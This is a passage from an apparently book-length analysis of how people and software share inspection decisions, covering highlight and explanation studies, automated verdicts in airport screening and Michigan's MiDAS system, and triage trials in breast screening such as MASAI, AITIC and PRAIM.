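Highlights can do harm when they mark the wrong place. Müller and colleagues ran two experiments in which people looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. In the first, 30 people from a university's participant pool examined moulds that each held 81 bars. At most one bar per mould had a small defect, such as a scratch or a hair. A message before each picture showed the software's classification, "faulty" or "okay". In half the trials with advice, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the software so they could choose its mistakes.

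On average, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and the time per picture from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. But in one picture in ten, the box surrounded a sound bar while the real fault was elsewhere. People made more errors on these pictures with the box than without it. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, though individuals varied a great deal.

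The software correctly judged the mould in those pictures to be faulty. Some participants probably checked the box, found nothing wrong and passed the mould. If so, the highlight led them to reject good advice that they might have accepted without it.

Müller and colleagues describe similar results from other fields. In one mammography study, when software marked healthy tissue in images that contained cancer, readers tended to conclude that the patient did not have cancer. In another study of medical images, complete circles around suspected tumours, compared with broken circles or a pair of bars, made people better at finding tumours inside the marked area but worse at finding those outside it. More noticeable highlights may therefore help more when they are right and do more harm when they are wrong.

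The software's accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the factory results and the chocolate results. At Siemens, 97.5% of the verdicts were correct, and the heatmaps presumably marked the right place in most cases. In the chocolate experiments, the verdict or the highlight was wrong in 30% of cases, but highlights still helped overall. A buyer should therefore ask about the accuracy of the highlights as well as the verdicts. Software with accurate verdicts can have much less accurate highlights, because developers often use a separate method to generate them.

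### Quotations from court files

Advice can also direct a reviewer to evidence in documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so court staff may be the only people who check the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages.

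The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They concluded that the court should have refused 4% outright, reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections first in 32%. They then built an assistant based on a large language model. For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages, extracts passages and checks that they appear in the file. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives the passages with links to the original pages.

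Sixty-six law students tested the assistant after 80 minutes of training. Each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and the researchers compared 204 reviews done with the assistant to 204 done without it. On the average requirement, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about 13 seconds, or 26%. Students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant.

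Several of the largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, they had to check the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Their accuracy on this check rose from 86% to 95%, and reviews took 30% less time. Where the evidence was usually in one place, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. As with the circuit boards, the advice seems to have helped by shortening the search.

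Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid cases. The share of defective cases they caught rose sharply on only one requirement, from 61% to 94% of 18 cases. There were too few defective cases to say much about the other requirements. The students had more time than court staff do, and they had a checklist that the court does not normally use, so the results may not carry over to the courthouse. The researchers are planning a year-long study there.

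Quotations are also better evidence that something is in a file than that it is missing. The reviewer can check the date of the last payment by reading the sentence the assistant quotes from the complaint. If the assistant reports that no such date appears, there may be nothing to quote, and the reviewer has to search the file or trust the assistant.

### When the form of advice matters

Explanations of AI advice usually make little difference to people's decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. People who received an AI's verdict with an explanation did better than people without any help, by 0.52 standard deviations on average. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the verdict alone, so an average person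 with an explanation would outperform about 54% of people with only the verdict.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The benefit was 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. By a rough calculation, the heatmaps improved performance by about one standard deviation at Siemens and half a standard deviation among the radiologists. Both figures are far above the average, and experiments as small as the one at Siemens often exaggerate effects.

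But there is also good reason to expect larger effects in visual inspection. Haag covers a much wider range of decisions, and many explanations show only which facts influenced the software, leaving the person to judge whether those facts justify the verdict. Haag found no significant difference between the main types of explanation and suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more. Someone choosing between job applicants, for example, has no quick way to check a recommendation. In five experiments on that task, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues found that explanations did not offset the harm done by wrong advice (*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 2024).

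The form of advice matters most when evidence is harder to find than to judge. A highlight or quotation can then replace much of the search, as long as it usually points to the right place. When judging the evidence is the hard part, highlights may increase people's agreement with the machine more than they improve people's ability to catch its mistakes.

When the hard part of inspection is finding the defect, changing the display can help more than improving the software. At Siemens, the workers who were shown only a score made about 13 errors each, nearly all by overruling the machine when it was right. If they had overruled a perfect machine at the same rate, they would still have made about 13 errors each.

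## The case for letting the machine decide

If workers overrule a machine mostly when it is right, not letting them overrule it should reduce errors. At the Siemens factory, the software alone made fewer errors than the workers who saw only its score. Letting the machine decide also saves labour, because no one has to look at every item.

Supporters of automated designs think the Siemens result has a general cause. Software, unlike people, applies the same rule to every case. Psychologists made this argument long before automated inspection existed.

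### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a short book on how to predict such things as whether a patient would recover. He compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts of a case and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table turns the facts into an answer that nobody adjusts. Statistical prediction did at least as well in nearly all of the roughly 20 studies that allowed a comparison at the time. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with making the comparison central to applied psychology and with defending it against critics who thought the contrast artificial.

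William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 such studies in a meta-analysis published in 2000. The formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the professional did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to a draw, which still favours the formula if it costs less to use. These results are a little less one-sided than Meehl's claim, in a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician.

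Doctors do better in some later comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors it was compared with. There was usually a trade-off between the two, as one would expect if the rules and the doctors differed mainly in their decision thresholds.

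A bigger difficulty in applying Meehl's argument to inspection is that the formulas used evidence that had already been collected. In one early comparison, of patients treated with shock therapy, many of the "facts" in the formula were psychiatric staff's impressions. The studies therefore show that a formula can combine evidence at least as well as a professional, but not that a machine can collect it. Inspectors have to find a crack before they can judge it, so Meehl's evidence supports automating the decision more than automating the search.

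### What consistency is worth

Given the same facts, a formula always gives the same answer, whereas a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next. When the radiologists in the 1959 study contradicted their own earlier readings, at least one of the two readings must have been wrong.

Signal detection theory can show how much such inconsistency costs. Suppose an inspector's decision threshold drifts randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of s, measured in the same units as the evidence. The drift has the same effect as extra noise in the evidence, so it lowers the inspector's discriminability:

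measured d′ = d′ with a steady threshold ÷ √(1 + s²)

An inspector with a fixed threshold might have a d′ of 2.69, like the machine in the invented example. If s is 0.5, the measured d′ falls to about 2.41, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the hit rate drops from 85% to 78%. The shifting threshold makes the inspector miss seven more of every hundred defects, even though their underlying ability to tell defective items from good ones hasn't changed.

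People also tend to raise their threshold for calling a part defective when defects are rare, whereas software with a fixed threshold applies the same one even after 5,000 good parts in a row.

However, software is consistent only if its input is. Dust or a change in the light can produce different results for two photographs of the same part, and Drury and Sinclair's prototype was less consistent than the human inspectors.

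### Letting the alarm stand

Airport security allows a more direct comparison because airports use both arrangements. Software for cabin baggage draws a coloured frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be explosive. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also supplies screener training, screeners in some countries examine the framed area and decide whether the bag needs a secondary search. In others, every bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to secondary search, where staff test it for traces of explosive and may open it.

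*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with screening without the software. In two experiments with professional screeners at two international airports, detection was best when the alarm took effect automatically. This produced slightly more false alarms than the other arrangements, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable in practice.

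With the software, screeners in their first year became substantially better at detecting both bare explosives and complete bombs, which have wires and a detonator. Experienced screeners were already good at detecting complete bombs and improved only on bare explosives. CASRA adds that the screeners in this study tended to ignore many alarms and sometimes had trouble telling bare explosives from harmless organic material.

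The researchers' "automated decision" is only partly automated. The software can send a bag to be searched but can't clear one, and a screener still has to check the remaining bags for guns and knives, which the software does not look for. Of the four designs, this is the divided one. The study tests whether a person should be able to cancel the software's alarm, not whether the checkpoint can do without people.

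Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, show how much letting people cancel the software's alarms can worsen results. They analysed the results of 98 professional screeners who each judged 384 images. Some images contained a bomb, gun or knife built into a laptop or another electrical device. The researchers set the simulated software to flag 12 of the 16 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and to raise false alarms on 9% of images without a bomb.

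Screeners who could cancel the alarms found fewer bombs than the software had flagged. They dismissed 42% of the correct alarms when the devices were in separate trays and 54% when the devices were inside bags, which made the images harder to read. Most alarms were false, so screeners had some reason to doubt an alarm when they could not see a bomb in the frame.

None of the groups in this experiment had to send every alarm to a search. The table shows estimates of what would have happened if they had. The estimates use the published averages and assume that screeners would have treated the other images the same way and that the secondary search would have found every bomb that reached it.

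| | Screener can cancel the alarm | Every alarm leads to a search |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in trays: bombs found | 54% | 85% |
| Devices in trays: harmless images flagged | 9% | 18% |
| Devices in bags: bombs found | 39% | 80% |
| Devices in bags: harmless images flagged | 4% | 13% |

On these estimates, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 1.9 for devices in trays and from about 1.5 to 2.0 for devices in bags, so the improvement does not come only from flagging more bags. The screeners discarded useful information when they cancelled alarms.

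Letting the machine decide adds about 90 searches for every 1,000 harmless bags. If one bag in a million contained a bomb (an assumed figure), an airport would do roughly 250,000 extra searches for each additional bomb it found. It might accept the extra work, because a search takes minutes and a bomb could destroy an aircraft. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that triggers an alarm. But they put the false-alarm rates of current systems of this kind at 6% to 20%, and at the upper end an airport would have to search one harmless bag in five.

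The machine's results were less favourable on a larger set of images. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (2025), an expert reviewed the verdicts that security inspectors and a detection model had given on 33,819 images. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Inspectors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90.3% | 96.1% |
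| False-alarm rate | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Misses | 840 | 339 |
| False alarms | 1,224 | 4,952 |
| d′ | about 3.0 | about 2.6 |

The machine found more contraband, but the inspectors were better at telling contraband from harmless items. With a lower threshold, they might have matched the machine's hit rate with fewer false alarms. The machine raised about seven more false alarms than the inspectors for each extra item it found. That ratio is low partly because a quarter of the images contained contraband. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be about 250 to one if the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

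Both hit rates are probably overestimates. The published table has no category for contraband that both the inspectors and the machine missed, and the correct answers depend on a single expert's judgement.

### Results without a human reader

Some medical software already gives patients a result that no doctor has checked. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the back of the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

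The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software found about 87% of those who had more than mild disease and wrongly referred about 10% of those who did not. At those rates, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had the disease, it would miss about 13 and send about 90 others to a specialist unnecessarily. The trial measured the software against expert graders, so it does not show whether the software does better than a specialist who examines the patient in person. But many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations, and for them the alternative to the software may be no examination.

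The software also checks for only one disease, so a patient can get a good result and still have another eye disease, such as glaucoma, that a specialist might have noticed. Track inspectors complain of the same limitation in automated systems.

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. In a test on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, published in 2023, it correctly left 99.1% of the abnormal images to radiologists. It did so by being very cautious, clearing only 28% of the normal ones. ChestLink divides the work between software and radiologists, as do proposals to let software clear some mammograms. IDx-DR comes closer to full automation because it gives a result to every patient whose photographs are good enough.

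In both examples, regulators accepted software that answers a narrow question and has a measured error rate, and the patients it flags are examined further. Neither example shows that machines in general are ready to decide alone. Patients whom the software wrongly clears are not examined again until their next test or until symptoms appear.

### The same mistake thousands of times

The consistency that makes a rule attractive also means a bad rule goes wrong in every case it applies to. Michigan's unemployment agency had this problem with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared benefit claimants' statements with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

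One of MiDAS's methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked for the first month, lost the job and then properly claimed benefits could therefore appear to have been earning while unemployed. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

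The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. It concluded that about 34,000 of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong (85%). Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, but even then, 44% of the findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

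An official with the same mistaken idea about earnings would have harmed only the people whose files that official handled. Colleagues might also have decided similar cases differently, which would have given someone a reason to ask who was right. MiDAS produced no such disagreements, because it applied the same method throughout the state.

A rule can also work well on the cases its makers tested and fail when the cases change. A supplier may switch to a shinier metal, or a bomb-maker may use a material that the software has never processed. People find unfamiliar items difficult too, as the airport-screening game suggested, but a puzzled inspector can stop and ask. Software that can only output "accept" or "reject" will output one of them even for an image unlike any it has processed before.

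Failures are hardest to notice when the machine produces no output and everyone assumes that nothing is wrong. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and software that call out when a ball lands outside the court, and play continues if there is no call.

On 6 July, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, a shot by Kartal landed well out, but no call came. A correct call would have won Pavlyuchenkova the game. The umpire stopped play and ordered a replay of the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the point and the game, but she won the match.

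The organisers said afterwards that an operator had switched off the tracking on part of the court by mistake, and that it had stayed off for one game. Three balls that should have been called out landed there in that game. The umpire called two of them himself, although nobody had told him that the system was off. The lapse is poor evidence about the accuracy of automated line calling, but it shows that an automated system still depends on the people who run it. It also shows why a machine needs to signal that it is working, since the umpire could not tell from the lack of a call whether the ball was in or the tracking was off.

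### Audits, test items and fallback rules

Supporters of automation reply that repeated software faults are easier to find and fix than scattered human errors. An engineer who discovers that a program misses a type of crack can recheck the stored images and correct every copy of the software much faster than anyone could correct a hundred inspectors. This argument is convincing as long as someone discovers the fault, which depends on the kind of error it causes.

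Checking for false alarms takes little work. If 85% of fraud findings are wrong, a reviewer who examines 20 of them at random should find about 17 mistakes. Michigan could have found the problem with MiDAS in its first weeks by having experienced staff check a small sample before the agency demanded any money.

Misses are much harder to find this way. In the invented example, the machine passes 9,118 items, 10 of which are defective. An auditor who examines 300 of the passed items at random and makes no mistakes has only a 28% chance of finding a defective one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to examine about a quarter of the passed items, which would undo much of the saving.

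Test items are more efficient than random audits. A factory can regularly send parts with known defects down the line, much as airports insert pictures of weapons to test screeners. If the software has stopped detecting hairline cracks, the first few cracked test parts will show it. But test items reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. A random audit can turn up a defect that nobody expected, so a factory has reason to use both.

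Fallback rules cover cases in which the machine should not give a verdict. IDx-DR rejects photographs that are too poor to analyse, and staff can then take new ones or send the patient to a specialist. Software can also refer images to a person when they differ greatly from its training images, though it may fail to recognise some of them. These rules need someone who can take over and knows when to do so. The Wimbledon umpire was in position and had the authority to make the calls, but he did not know that the machine had stopped making them.

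After the match, the organisers removed the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking by hand, which prevents a repeat of the mistake. The change would not help an umpire if a camera failed for some other reason, unless the system also signalled that it had stopped working.

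## The case for dividing the cases between machine and person

A machine that makes too many mistakes to decide every case may still be reliable on the easy ones. Most inspected items are sound, many of them obviously so. In a divided design, software clears the obviously sound items and people judge the rest, including the difficult cases. Supporters argue that this saves much of the labour that full automation would save.

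### The routing rule

The software scores each item by how likely it is to be defective. The simplest rule uses one cut-off, with items below it passing unseen and items above it going to a person. With two cut-offs, the software also handles the highest-scoring items itself, for example by rejecting them, so people see only the items in between.

Researchers tried such rules on stored mammograms before using them on patients. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 simulation by Dembrower and colleagues, using scans from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 without. No radiologist read scans that scored below the lower cut-off. Women whose scans scored above the upper cut-off would have had further tests, such as an MRI, even if two radiologists had found nothing. The results suggested that software could halve the radiologists' work. In another simulation, described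 in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the software automatically recalled the women with the most suspicious scans, which reduced the workload by 62.6% and false alarms by 25.1%.

A cut-off can also separate two kinds of human inspection, such as one reader and two, or a quick look and a long one.

### What is left for people to find

In the invented example from the first section, a person inspects 10,000 items, finds 80 of the 100 defects and raises 495 false alarms. Suppose a machine first clears 6,000 of the items, including 5 defective ones. People then inspect the other 4,000, which contain 95 defects, and must find 84% of those defects to reach 80 again. To sort the items this accurately, the machine needs a d′ of only about 1.9, well below the person's 2.49.

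Raising the hit rate from 80% to 84% may be easier than expected, because defects now make up 2.4% of the pile instead of 1%, and people flag items more readily when defects are more common. If the person's d′ stays the same, a threshold low enough to find 84% of the defects produces about 270 false alarms, far fewer than 495, because there are fewer sound items to misjudge. The threshold has to move less than half as far as the formula for the best threshold implies, so even people who adjust too little might manage it. If the employer keeps all its inspectors, they can also spend two and a half times as long on each item.

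However, d′ may change. The machine clears the items that look soundest, so the sound items left for people tend to resemble defects.

It also matters which defects the machine clears. If they are so faint that the person would have missed them anyway, the 80 defects the person would find are all still in the pile, and the person's hit rate on it is already 84%. If they are obvious to a person, the design misses defects that the person would have caught under the old arrangement.

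### One radiologist or two

The largest trials of routing have been in breast screening. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, from the news site ecancer, describes this double reading as standard. Nearly all the women screened are healthy, so routing could save a lot of work.

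The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. Software called Transpara scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

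A radiologist looked at every image in MASAI. The study tested whether software can decide which women's images need a second reader, so it was an advisory design with a routing rule added. It did not test whether software can clear women by itself. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in comments published by AJMC that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They are the closest available count of misses. The results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the numbers of readings come from EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*.

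| MASAI | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly passed) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met that criterion, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

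The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because every cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused harm. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. The next screening might have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm.

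Removing a second reader is very unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the extra detections presumably came from the highlighted areas or from greater care with high-scoring scans. The routing cut readings by 44%, with no sign that it caused more cancers to be missed.

### Scans that nobody reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by letting software clear exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compares two strategies on 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, exams that the Transpara software scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without the software.

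In the paired design, each woman's exam went through both strategies, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. The counts below come from OncoDaily's summary, which has the same title.

| AITIC | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
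| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

With the AI strategy, the workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%. However, recalls rose by 14.8%, above the researchers' limit of 5%, so the strategy failed that part of the trial. It found 30 more cancers but also recalled roughly 190 more healthy women.

These figures resemble the invented example. The software cleared 64% of the exams, which contained 11 (4%) of the 252 cancers that either strategy found. The remaining exams had about 21 known cancers per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 in the whole group. The radiologists had to find 198 of the 241 cancers in the remaining exams to match the standard strategy, and they found 228.

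Seeing a higher share of cancers probably made radiologists readier to recall women, but that can't explain most of the gain. Assuming the 252 known cancers were all there were, lowering the recall threshold enough to produce the extra false alarms would have found only about five more cancers. The software's help with the remaining exams more likely explains the rest.

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard one missed, and missed 24 that the standard one found. Eleven of those 24 were in exams the AI had cleared, and radiologists had read the other 13 with AI support and passed them. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, repeats the researchers' comparison of 11 cancers missed with the software and 54 missed without it. Comparing 24 with 54 is fairer and still favours the AI strategy. ScreenPoint Medical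 adds that in 91% of the cleared cases, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer, so most of these cancers were probably faint.

The trial can't show how many cancers the software cleared in total. The researchers know about the 11 only because radiologists using the standard strategy also read those exams, so the results don't include any cancer that both strategies missed.

OncoDaily notes that waiting for interval cancers would not show which strategy is safer either. Once one strategy finds a cancer, the woman gets treatment, so nobody can observe whether the cancer would have surfaced before her next screening if only the other strategy had been used. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman had only one kind of screening.

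Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared exams were in tomosynthesis scans, which show the breast in thin layers. By a rough calculation, radiologists found 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. The software may be worse at clearing tomosynthesis exams, or the layered images may have helped radiologists find more of the cancers that the software missed. Until someone knows which, a clinic shouldn't assume that a cut-off chosen for one type of scan suits another.

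Regulators have not approved this use. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certification covers clearing exams without a human reader. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

### Routing in everyday screening

PRAIM, a study of routine breast screening in Germany, shows what radiologists do when software sorts the exams but they still read every one. The study followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

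The software, Vara MG, used two cut-offs. It tagged the 57% of exams with the lowest suspicion as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It set a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% with the highest suspicion. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area and prompting the radiologist to reconsider. In the AI group, radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their verdict 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

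Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI support.

Those figures depend heavily on adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each exam, and some used it for exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000, and recalls were higher with AI support. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with simulations and a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none. The study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of the researchers worked for the software company.

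The median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged exams in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than without AI.

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. They found 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group, where they did not see the tags. The numbers are small and the radiologists' choices may have affected them, but the lower rate in the AI group is what we would expect if the tag makes people look less carefully. If so, having a person read every exam tagged normal protects patients less than it seems.

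### Withholding advice when the machine is unsure

Software can also divide the work within a case by giving advice where its confidence is high and leaving the other questions to the person, which researchers call selective prediction. They have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that people who get no advice decide as they would if there were no machine.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read case notes for patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the software's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in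 place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

The results below cover only the questions on which the software's predictions were withheld or would have been.

| | No AI | Misleading advice shown | Misleading advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated (misses) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false alarms) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

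Withholding the advice brought false alarms back to the level without AI, but misses stayed as high as with misleading advice. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or concentrated on the causes for which the software gave a score. Misses rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the others, so training might help. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

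The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so every wrong one stayed hidden. This favored selective prediction, because real software would have to rely on its own confidence scores and would sometimes show a wrong prediction with a high score.

The result also weakens the evidence from simulations of how people would perform on the cases a machine leaves to them, because people may act differently when they are told that the machine has left a case to them.

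### Independent verdicts and a tie-breaker

Under another rule, a person and a machine each judge the case without seeing the other's verdict. If they agree, the verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call this a hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice*.

If a person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right with probability

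hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The procedure gives the right answer when the first person and the machine agree on it, or when they disagree and the second person sides with whichever is right. If the machine is right 90% of the time, each person must be right more than 75% of the time for the procedure to beat the machine alone.

In the invented example, the procedure would find about 93 defects, three more than the machine alone, and raise about 100 false alarms, a fifth as many as the person alone. The second person would have to inspect about 1,230 items. False alarms fall so far because two of the three judges must wrongly reject a sound item to raise one.

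Real errors are related, however, because an item that confuses one judge often confuses the others. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The rule was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the machine's advice, and did better in all ten datasets.

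This was because people seldom changed their minds. When the machine was right and the person had disagreed with it, people who received its advice switched to its verdict only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the machine's verdict agreed with it in 71% of such cases. But when the machine was wrong, the second person rejected its verdict only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice rejected it 80% of the time. The rule was therefore about 12 points less accurate than advice when the machine was wrong. It was still more accurate overall because the machine was right in 77% of cases.

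A factory or clinic with much worse software might get the opposite result. The rule also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on detecting fake hotel reviews, a task that unaided people got right only 51% of the time.

A tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the rule takes more human work than a single inspector but less than double reading. However, the test was a re-analysis, and the people whose verdicts served as tie-breakers had judged the cases without knowing of any dispute. Someone whose job is settling disputes would know that each case was disputed and, as with withheld advice, might decide differently.

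### A human decides and a machine hears appeals

In baseball, the person judges first and the machine second, the reverse of the usual order. The home-plate umpire calls a ball or a strike on each pitch the batter doesn't swing at. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the batter, catcher or pitcher challenge a call, which an automated tracking system then settles. Each team starts the game with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds.

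Players challenged 10,557 calls in the season and had 5,686, or 54%, overturned, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth, when there was often little reason to save one. A limit on appeals therefore seems to make people save them for clear mistakes.

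The success rate of challenges is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players challenge the calls they doubt. Three weeks into the season, they had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports in *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*, and the umpire's call stood on the rest.

Appeals to a machine depend on someone noticing a mistake and wanting it corrected. In baseball, every wrong call hurts one of the teams, and both are watching. In most inspection, only false alarms hurt someone who is likely to notice and object. A supplier will contest the rejection of a good part, but a smuggler has no reason to appeal when a screener misses contraband, and a patient with an undetected cancer doesn't know about the mistake. Appeals could therefore reduce false alarms in factories or benefit offices, but they would leave most misses uncorrected.

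### The cases that nobody sees

The main objection to a divided design is that nobody looks at the cases the machine clears. If the software cannot recognise a certain kind of defect, the inspectors never see one and cannot notice the pattern.

Supporters reply that the owner can have people inspect a random sample of cleared cases. As with a fully automated line, these checks seldom find a miss. AITIC had one known cancer for every 1,800 cleared exams. At that rate, rereading a random 5% of 100,000 cleared exams would find about three cancers on average. If the software missed three times as many cancers, the checks would find about eight. Random checks can therefore reveal a serious failure, but a small one could go unnoticed for years.

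The people doing the checks also have to look carefully, and PRAIM's reading times suggest that they may not if they know the software has cleared an exam. A clinic could avoid this by mixing the sample into the radiologists' ordinary work without a label. Adding cases from just below the cut-off, where missed defects are likely to be most common, would also help, as long as the random sample still covers the rest.

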